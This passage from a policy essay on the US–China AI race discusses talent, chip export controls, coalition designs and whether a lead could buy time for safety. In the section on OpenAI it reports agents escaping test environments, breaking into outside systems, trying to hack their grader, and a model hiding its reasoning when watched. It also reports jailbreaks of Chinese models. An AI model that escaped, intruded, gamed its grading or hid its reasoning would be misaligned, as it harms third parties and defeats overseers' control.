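Simon favours what he calls smart openness, meaning free access to education and basic research with tight controls in a few sensitive fields. For AI labs, that would mean restricting access to weights and the most valuable methods by job, regardless of nationality. Such limits also guard against Americans who might sell secrets for money. They don't solve the problem of pressure on employees' relatives abroad. The deemed export rule handles this badly, because it stops covering a Chinese engineer once he gets a green card, even if his parents still live in China. If Washington speeds up green cards to keep researchers, it therefore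 also gives up this control over them sooner.

### If chips are the bottleneck

If a lab is short of chips, another researcher mostly has to wait to use them. Suppose 10% of American researchers left for a rival with half as many. Under the same formula, with an exponent of 0.3, American labs would slow by about 3% and the rival would speed up by nearly 6%, so the lead would shrink by about a month each year. With an exponent of 0.1, it would shrink by about ten days. Nobody knows the right exponent, but in either case a departure much larger than any in the data would shrink the lead by less than the two months that IFP's rate implies China would lose without rented chips.

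The formula leaves out what researchers know when they move. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a Chinese lab knows which expensive experiments failed, which can save the new employer compute it lacks. RAND's figures imply that stealing a full year of new American methods would give a thief about five months of progress, and a few well-placed recruits might legally bring a good part of that. Researchers who leave Chinese labs for American ones bring less new knowledge, partly because Chinese labs publish so much. This is a reason to prioritize keeping frontier lab staff over attracting large numbers of researchers from abroad.

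Talent may matter most in chipmaking, where China is weakest. Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at TSMC, became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017, and within five years SMIC was making chips two generations more advanced than those it sold when he arrived. The October 2022 rules limit how Americans may help Chinese chip firms. These limits get less attention than immigration policy but serve a similar purpose, since they stop expertise from moving even when the person can.

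A student who starts an American doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in about 2032. If OpenAI gets the automated researchers it expects by 2028, labs will be able to use compute to do most of the work that student would have done on making models more capable. Student visas would then do little for America's lead during the dangerous years, though they would still be good for American science. Work permits for experienced people would help more, because they take effect within months. If AI arrives more slowly, student visas would matter more than work permits, and the fall in the number of Chinese students choosing America could turn out to be a bigger loss than any caused by the H-1B fee.

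## Who would be in the coalition and what would hold it together

Each of the strategy's tools depends on what other governments do. A lab in Beijing can get chips through Malaysia that Washington won't license for it, and a Chinese factory that can't buy an American machine may buy a Japanese one. The strategy therefore needs a group of states that refuse to sell the same things, even after refusing becomes expensive.

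### Who holds which part of the supply chain

No country can make an AI chip by itself.

| Stage | Main holders |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | United States (Nvidia, AMD) |
| Manufacturing them | Taiwan (TSMC), with some advanced factories in South Korea and the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML), with German optics and lasers; Japan for older types |
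| Other chipmaking equipment | United States (Applied Materials), Japan (Tokyo Electron) |
| Processing critical minerals | China |
| Data centres for advanced AI | United States about 75%, China 14%, European Union under 5% |

The figures in the last row come from *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The United States has most of the world's AI computing power but depends on its allies to make more. The Dutch, Japanese and Koreans can stop China from making advanced chips, but they have few large data centres. Each side has something the other needs, which is the best reason to think a coalition could hold.

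Taiwan is the coalition's weak point because TSMC makes nearly all the chips in question, China claims the island as its territory, and most of the states that might join have no formal diplomatic relations with it.

### Amodei's design

Amodei set out a detailed design for the coalition in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny both to adversaries. They would use compatible rules to test frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A company could then do much the same work to satisfy every member's regulators, which would benefit Anthropic as well as the public. Members would also pool intelligence on terrorists who misuse AI, speed up each other's approval of new drugs, and cooperate if AI caused mass unemployment.

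Two of the conditions go beyond trade. Members would use AI to defend each other, producing enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power for the whole group. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home, similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States. One example is a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own people. Each state would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the standards. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually.

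He doesn't say who would decide whether a member has broken the rules, what the penalty would be, or whether members would have to fight for Taiwan. The hardest problem is that the coalition's aims call for different members. Denying chips to China takes the cooperation of every country through which chips pass, including Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies. A strict ban on using AI for repression would keep some of those countries out. A coalition of committed democracies could more credibly claim to be careful, but China could more easily buy chips through countries outside it.

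### Carnegie's looser network

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a much looser coalition, a network whose members needn't agree on all AI policy. Their main concern is where the data centres go. They want most of the world's AI built in democracies, because a government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its own soil.

To find out what attracts builders, they modelled the costs and revenues of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A year's delay would cost an American project about $550 million, or 5.5% of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, about $441 million. They estimate that a large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. With a further year's delay, the United States would fall from second place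 to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The timelines are partly guesswork, and the team calls its conclusions tentative, but the cost of delay is large enough that the main result probably holds.

They advise democracies to shorten the queues for permits and grid connections and not to spend public money on subsidies. Internationally, they suggest shared safety research, faster approval of investment between allies, and preferential chip access for members.

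They also write that democracies need to shift relative progress, not speed up progress overall. But nearly everything they recommend would bring data centres online sooner, and little of it would slow anybody down. If it worked, the coalition would have a larger lead, but the dangerous systems would arrive earlier. Someone who wants the lead to buy time should accept this only if the coalition later slows down by more than it sped up.

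### The coalition that exists

The closest thing to either design is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. The first seven countries to sign were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By June 2026 it had 24 members, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union had just signed, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported, while Taiwan took part without signing.

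Pax Silica has grown quickly partly because it requires little of its members. Its founding declaration isn't binding, and IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* notes that members can coordinate on export controls without accepting legal restrictions. The Dutch government expects membership to help the country keep its leading role in chips. On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and agreed to set up working groups. They listed no goods that members must refuse to sell, and they didn't mention testing models or governments using AI against their own citizens.

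Two of the ten signatories, Qatar and the UAE, are autocracies. The Gulf states are important to the coalition because they have money, energy and few people who can block construction. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan 2025). In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for CNAS, Egan supports such deals if safeguards keep the Gulf from overtaking America in compute.

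Phillips-Robins and colleagues would work with the Gulf states but worry about relying on them, because the Gulf governments have close ties with China and want to use AI for surveillance. War is also a risk. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. The region also generated only a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. Under Amodei's conditions, the UAE would have to give up some of the surveillance before joining the coalition, but the United States has let it in without asking for this.

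### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

Equipment controls are the coalition's most important joint achievement so far, and the Netherlands adopted them in stages. In 2019 it stopped ASML from exporting its best machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light, to Chinese customers. In 2023 it did the same for the best of the older deep-ultraviolet machines, as Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) recounts.

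Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that takes Trump's side against Congress, describes how the first refusal happened. A Chinese customer was waiting for an extreme-ultraviolet machine that contained too few American parts for Washington to block the sale. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, took the matter to Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

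By October 2022 the United States had restricted its own toolmakers, who had good reason to fear that Dutch and Japanese rivals would take their customers. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms. In July Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules named China, which let each government present the decision as its own.

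Washington then claimed authority over two more models of Dutch chipmaking equipment because they contained American technology. In September 2024 the Dutch updated their rules and took over the licensing of both. An ally that adopts matching controls can therefore run them itself. When the United States extended its authority over foreign-made equipment that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own controls.

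The MATCH Act would give allies a deadline to adopt matching export controls before Washington imposes them. The Senate version described by Amuse on X allows 150 days, plus one waiver of up to 90. The Dutch government called this unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, insists that allies should agree on export controls together. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, the White House has told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

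The Dutch have a point. China supplied 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and MATCH would make the company give up much of that business. Meanwhile, Washington has licensed American chips for sale to China, though few have shipped. The OVERWATCH Act, in the same package, would stop Washington from licensing better chips, so the two bills together would treat allies more fairly than MATCH alone. Amodei wants a coalition of sovereign states, yet he also calls MATCH a good first step. If the coalition's most important rule is imposed by ultimatum, members will obey it grudgingly and look for exceptions.

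### The temptation to sell

Suppose ten members could each earn $2 billion a year by selling China a machine, and each member's sales did $500 million of harm a year to every member, including the seller, by shortening the coalition's lead. A member that sells is $1.5 billion better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten sell, each earns $2 billion and suffers $5 billion of harm, so they would all be better off if none of them sold.

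Members are more tempted to sell to China when it can get the same thing from several countries, because a member that refuses loses the sale without preventing anything. This is the case with rented computing power. According to The National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as American controls on China tightened, and much of the computing power from those chips served Chinese customers.

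The situation is different for a product that only one country makes. ASML has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet machines, so the Netherlands can keep them out of China by refusing to export them. In the example, the Dutch would lose $1.5 billion by refusing, and the other nine members would gain $4.5 billion between them. The others could pay the Dutch to refuse and leave every member better off, but nobody has done so. American governments have relied on pressure, which is cheaper but gives the Netherlands no lasting reason to want the controls. Amodei's offer of chips, defence and trade would be a form of payment, though it would go to every member alike rather than mainly to those with the most to lose.

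Partial controls also leave companies plenty to sell. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024 because Chinese factories bought the machines that were still legal after the Dutch tightened their rules. By one estimate, those factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

Refusing to sell chipmaking tools to China becomes harder to justify as China learns to make its own. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese firms' share of the country's spending on these tools has risen from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% in 2026. Once Chinese machines are good enough, the Dutch would gain nothing by refusing, and they would lose sales that help fund the research that keeps ASML ahead. The MATCH Act might make this happen sooner. This matters less for a strategy whose critical period is expected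 within a few years than for the Netherlands, which has to live with the consequences afterwards.

### When the largest member changes its mind

The United States has changed course more often than any other member, though the textbook danger is free-riding by small members. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo could buy none. Every other country was capped at 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027, not counting what approved cloud companies could install.

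This was the closest Washington has come to Amodei's plan of sharing chips within the coalition and denying them to those outside it, and it offended many friendly countries. The capped group included 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. It also included India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, which make up half of the governments that signed the San Francisco declaration. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions risks alienating allies and encouraging rival supply chains, and reports that even close allies want computing power that doesn't come from America.

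The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. That same month it agreed to let the UAE import 500,000 chips a year, ten times the rule's cap for all three years combined. Nothing replaced the rule for 18 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still think its preferential treatment of allies was a useful model, provided Washington negotiates the next version with them.

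Washington reversed itself on the H20 and on renting out computing power, as well as on the Diffusion Rule. Policy was not settled even inside the government. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

In late 2025 Trump also suspended, for a year, a rule that extended controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, as part of a truce in which Beijing eased its limits on rare-earth minerals. Amuse on X counts this as a success, because a president can bargain with a rule he is free to suspend. But it is a warning to allies that if the Netherlands gives up Chinese customers for a common policy, Washington may later trade away its own part of that policy for something the Dutch never wanted.

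Congress can reduce this risk by putting controls into law, because a president can't drop a statute as easily as a licensing policy. The bills that would impose controls on allies offend them, but they would also make the United States a more predictable partner.

### Countries that comply without joining

Within a day of signing the San Francisco declaration, Singapore became one of the five countries for which the November rule requires chip licences. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or blacklisting.

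Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the government doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them and can arrange checks by American officials, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Checks inside Singapore can catch only part of the problem, because many of the chips sold through it go elsewhere. Nvidia booked 22% of its global revenue there, but customers in Singapore use only 1% of the chips, and most of the rest never enter the country.

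Malaysia has more to lose. Data centres and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB, a bank, calculated that the American curbs would cut growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. That loss is small compared with losing access to American chips, and a finance minister promised that Malaysia would comply.

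Malaysia may lack the means to enforce curbs on Nvidia chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, will accept American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he refuses any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market. Malaysia will thus follow American rules about American goods and stay neutral about everything else. That may be enough for the next few years, since the best chips are American designs. It would no longer be enough if Huawei's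 chips became good substitutes, because Malaysia has promised nothing about those.

### Whether everyone has to be inside

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei for the Toda Peace Institute, objects to the closed membership itself. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI that escaped control, would threaten people whatever alliance their government belonged to. Ryan argues that a club of democracies is poorly placed to provide the verification and legitimacy that rules against such dangers need. Verification means seeing into the places where the danger is, and legitimacy means that those who must obey the rules had some part in writing them.

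Amodei compares AI with nuclear weapons, and Ryan thinks he missed the lesson. The nuclear age produced alliances, but rivals and friends also worked together to build the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectorate of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ryan concedes that verification is hard. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Ryan sees this difficulty as a reason to start early, and proposes a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI and an international body with power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

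Supporters of the coalition can answer that its membership would widen, as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. China and France joined the treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it came into force. Countries that sold nuclear technology also formed a closed group alongside the open treaty. They created the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and they set common conditions on their exports. The nuclear precedent therefore supports restricting exports as well as including rivals.

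But the nuclear treaty required most of its members only to give up the bomb and accept inspectors, and set no conditions on how they treated their own citizens. Amodei would require members to reject the use of AI for repression, and he regards the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to use AI to seize power. China would have to change how it governs to join, so his hope that the whole world will join is unlikely to come true while the present government lasts. One solution would be to open the safety rules to any state that accepts inspection, and reserve chips and defence for coalition members. Ryan's plan does not explain why the United States or China would let an international body block their models.

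### What the middle powers want

Countries other than America and China mostly want computing power on their own soil, a share of the profits and some say in the rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare their position to that of oil exporters. A country or bloc with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing power could gain influence if others believed it might switch that power off. France and the UAE are planning a joint data centre project worth over $30 billion, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has urged middle powers to work together. The Carnegie team thinks such groups would be too small to compete with China without the United States. That is probably true of frontier models but less obviously true of the rules for using them.

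Europe currently bargains badly, even though it has ASML, the one company that everybody needs. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* attributes this to the lack of a common industrial policy for semiconductors. Sefcovic reportedly asked trade ministers meeting in Brussels to handle the MATCH Act discreetly to avoid provoking Washington.

Britain wants to belong to the American group and also to write rules for a larger one. It has signed both Pax Silica declarations. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes China, so Britain would be proposing some of Amodei's safety rules to a government that his coalition would exclude. Britain has no chips to offer or withhold, and a compact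 that China and the United States could both sign would probably be modest. It would not require either of them to hand over chips or change how it governs.

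## Whether the leaders would use a lead for safety

Even a coalition that held together and stayed ahead would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if its members were more careful than their rivals and gave up part of their lead for safety. There is fairly good evidence that they are more careful, though most of it concerns three American companies. There is much less evidence on whether they would give up part of a lead, because until this year hardly anyone with power over AI had proposed it.

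### How the developers compare

The starkest comparison is still CAISI's test with a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is not a neutral judge, because its duties include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

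Staff of the China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make anthrax, fentanyl and napalm, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* It took them about five minutes, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed their accounts after one attempt. DeepSeek's own technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models.

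These results show that DeepSeek has put little effort into preventing misuse. They matter less than they seem to for open-weight models, because a determined user can retrain those to stop refusing. They also don't indicate whether a company would notice if its own model deceived it.

Chinese companies also publish less about safety. Anthropic found that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety test results. SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published results for 31, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those models had results published by launch.

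The 3.6% probably makes the companies look worse than they are. So many releases must include many minor variants that nobody would test separately, and SemiAnalysis gives no American figure for comparison. Its finding about the strongest models is more informative. No major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model along with public tests for cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. Chinese companies may run tests they don't publish.

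The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning nonprofit that Tegmark leads, had a panel of experts grade eight AI companies on safety in December 2025. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that Anthropic came first, just ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the three Chinese companies got a D or D-minus. No company got better than a C. So the leading American companies test more and tell the public more, but on the danger that worries Tegmark and Amodei most, losing control of AI that is smarter than people, the panel found that no company had a credible plan.

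### What happened at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 the worst known failures of control took place in the United States, which is supposed to be the cautious country. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. Amodei describes them as behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective", in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, lists other things they did. They took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected American census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

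Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew somebody was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

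American labs' accidents are better known than Chinese labs' accidents, but that doesn't show that American labs are more dangerous. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that neither country has a general law requiring companies to tell the public about such incidents. China has required companies to report serious ones to the authorities since 2025. American companies disclosed theirs this autumn, although they had no comprehensive federal duty to do so. Z.ai, by contrast, took down its public list of software flaws its model had found and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

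Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed internal systems, but none describes an attack on an outsider. Chinese labs train agents in much the same way as the leading labs, and Alibaba's researchers have written that agents will inevitably learn to cheat their scoring if trained hard enough. Chinese companies may have been luckier, their models may not yet be good enough at hacking to get out, or the companies may not have disclosed such attacks. The seven-month lag makes the second explanation quite likely, but it would stop being true within the year.

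OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened promises that would have set them back against competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, a change that the Center for AI Safety and over a thousand signatories criticized in November. Both changes make each company's precautions depend on what its competitors do. Having no close rivals could let companies be more careful, which might reassure supporters of the strategy, but OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, and chip controls don't widen the gap between them.

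### Whether democracies are the careful states

Governments' records are more mixed than the companies'. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats and models that copy themselves. Its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Kraus shows that this was part of a wider change. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit that year, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI. The Trump administration contributed a lot to this change but did not cause all of it. France had already turned against strict European rules for general-purpose models in 2023, after a French company, Mistral, began building them.

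China's government regulates AI more heavily than America's, but mostly for other purposes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, and thought they gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some measures. Beijing's latest safety framework also lists risks that safety researchers would recognise, such as models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. But SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no duties that depend on how capable a model is, and that the binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users.

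China also set up a counterpart to the Western safety institutes in February 2025. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it exists mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government, and did not appear to be built to test frontier models at home. They still took it as a sign that Chinese officials were talking more concretely about catastrophic risks.

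Washington has changed direction again since then. Kumari reports that President Trump still opposed a slowdown in September, but by then the White House had its de facto licensing system for frontier models, and it has since backed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The American government has gone from leading international safety efforts in 2023 to deriding them in early 2025 and partly reviving them in late 2026. Whether the United States would use a lead well therefore depends on who is in charge when dangerous systems arrive and how they view safety at the time.

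Democracies have one advantage whoever is in government, which is that their mistakes are harder to hide. The press, independent evaluators and foreign victims all helped bring the OpenAI incidents to light, and voters could react. Rodriguez notes that two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast. This is a decent reason to expect democracies to correct their mistakes sooner, but a weaker reason to expect them to be careful beforehand, and some kinds of accident may leave no time for correction.

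### What seven months would buy

Some precautions would barely shorten a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing a model for hacking and weapons abilities costs perhaps $25 million, against $25 to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs thought the figure would be closer to 1% of training costs, including staff, complexity and delay. Later rules might add another 1%. With both, a country with ten times its rival's compute would train as though it had 9.8 times as much. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, that would shorten its lead by about three days, so a company could not reasonably cite competition with China as a reason to skip such tests.

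Stopping to fix what the tests reveal takes much longer. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead, of which the United States might use six months to make its own systems safe. The same share of today's seven-month lead, a quarter, is 53 days, which would be enough for a pause like OpenAI's but not much more.

Amodei was sceptical then about persuading rival powers to slow down, because the evidence of danger was too weak, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce some. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about the need to slow, because AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply over the summer and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He also thought that researchers could now use extra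 time well. In 2023, he wrote, studying the risks of AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn why.

He therefore wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. If the coalition used a quarter of its lead for this, the proportion he gave earlier, it would need to be four to eight years ahead. Its entire lead is now only seven months. If his worry about the internet is right, American labs could build such a swarm between March and September 2027, and Chinese labs about seven months later. If America alone delayed by a year, Chinese labs would get there about five months before American ones.

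In his November essay, Amodei makes a more modest proposal, a law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. If companies produced such a model every six months and did nothing useful during the wait, they would lose four to six months a year, and a rival at full speed would close a seven-month lead in 14 to 21 months. In practice they would lose less, since people and older models could keep working. The present lead can support a slowdown of about this size for a limited time.

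Other people want far more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". No plausible lead would be long enough for that, and the plan's proponents rely on a verified agreement between the United States and China.

### If the followers slow down too

These calculations all assume that Chinese labs would keep their current pace while American labs slowed. ChinaTalk argued in a December 2026 analysis that Chinese labs would slow too, because much of their speed comes from following American ones. It uses "drafting" to mean all the benefits of following, including distillation, and estimates that drafting halves a gap that would otherwise be 13 to 14 months.

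These estimates imply two limits on how much of their lead American labs would lose by slowing down. At one extreme, Chinese labs continue at their current pace, and the lead shrinks by a month for every month of American delay. At the other, Chinese labs slow down with the Americans and stay seven months behind them, until they fall back to the progress they could have made alone, about 13.5 months behind where American labs would have been at full speed.

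| American delay | Lead left if Chinese labs keep their speed | Lead left if they depend on following |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | 1.5 months |
| 24 months | China 17 months ahead | China 10.5 months ahead |

The last column is too optimistic, because Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned and could go on studying the American models already on sale. The middle column is too pessimistic, because Chinese labs would lose at least something. It therefore looks as though the leaders could delay for six months without losing their lead, but they could delay for a year only if most of ChinaTalk's assumptions hold. Under either column's assumptions, a two-year delay would lose them the lead.

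ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. One is for governments to restrict what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it. This would use up a chunk of the lead, but ChinaTalk thinks probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one would expect.

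By the same reasoning, the restriction would gain only limited time. At IFP's rate, halving a lab's compute causes a one-time delay of about three months. To gain a full year, American labs would have to cut their compute to a thirteenth, which would leave them roughly level with Chinese labs. The true delay from a given cut would be longer, because labs also need compute to discover better methods. But a slowdown that gives up little of the lead in this way will also be short.

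The other approach is to hold finished models back from the public for longer while companies test them. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese labs and American companies delay their releases by six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. Anthropic has already done something similar with Mythos. However, ChinaTalk says this isn't pacing, because companies' abilities keep growing internally. Delayed release gives defenders time to repair software and makes misuse less likely. But while it may preserve the lead, it does little about loss of control, which could begin inside the company and is the danger Amodei gives as his reason for slowing.

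The analysis also depends on how well American companies can stop the copying. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. ChinaTalk is wary of both figures, because resellers still offer access and because anyone who uses a model for programming can see every action it takes, even if its reasoning stays hidden. If the defences hold, the American lead would grow towards 13 months without any pacing, but slowing America would no longer slow China. After a year's delay, the lead would be about a month and a half whether or not the defences hold, because China's own pace determines it in both cases.

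Some direct evidence suggests that Chinese labs suffer when copying gets harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that, according to one person familiar with the matter, better safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.ai's new flagship model. But in the meantime Z.ai released a smaller model, built on an existing one, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. One would expect this if Chinese labs owed part of their progress to following others and much of the rest to their own ingenuity.

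Parrack is more confident than ChinaTalk and bases his case on compute. He puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one for the country and about 3.5 to one between leading labs. He estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute does research 1.9 times as fast, so research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American lab could cut its research compute to twice a Chinese rival's, spend the rest on safety and security, and still do research about 1.4 times as fast as the rival. It would be going about a quarter slower than it could, so 18 months of progress would take two years. Parrack adds that slowing down might not set a lab back overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

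Parrack's calculations leave out drafting, which is presumably why the lead in months has not been growing all along, as they imply it should have. He calls the lead functionally illusory if China can steal or distil it overnight, but he takes this risk as another reason to slow down, since companies need time to secure their models. He also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. Four equal Chinese labs working together would have slightly more compute than one American lab with 3.5 times the compute of each.

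The size of a lead is also hard to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. To give up two months of a seven-month lead safely, a government would have to know the lead to within a month or so, but credible estimates for a single Chinese model have differed by three or four months.

### Who would decide to slow down

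A national lead doesn't give any one company time to be careful. A lab that is seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American one, and Rodriguez notes that every week a company holds back, its competitors may take its customers, investors and researchers. The government therefore has to ensure that companies can use the lead to be careful. Amodei said in 2025 that Western companies can all be "brought under the same law", which is not possible between the United States and China. In his September plan, he adds that some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support.

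People who think AI is very dangerous doubt that this would be enough. thezvi accepts that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. He reports that Anthropic promised evaluators employee-like access but has given them less, because it has trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that a badly behaved company could easily game the required risk reports. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

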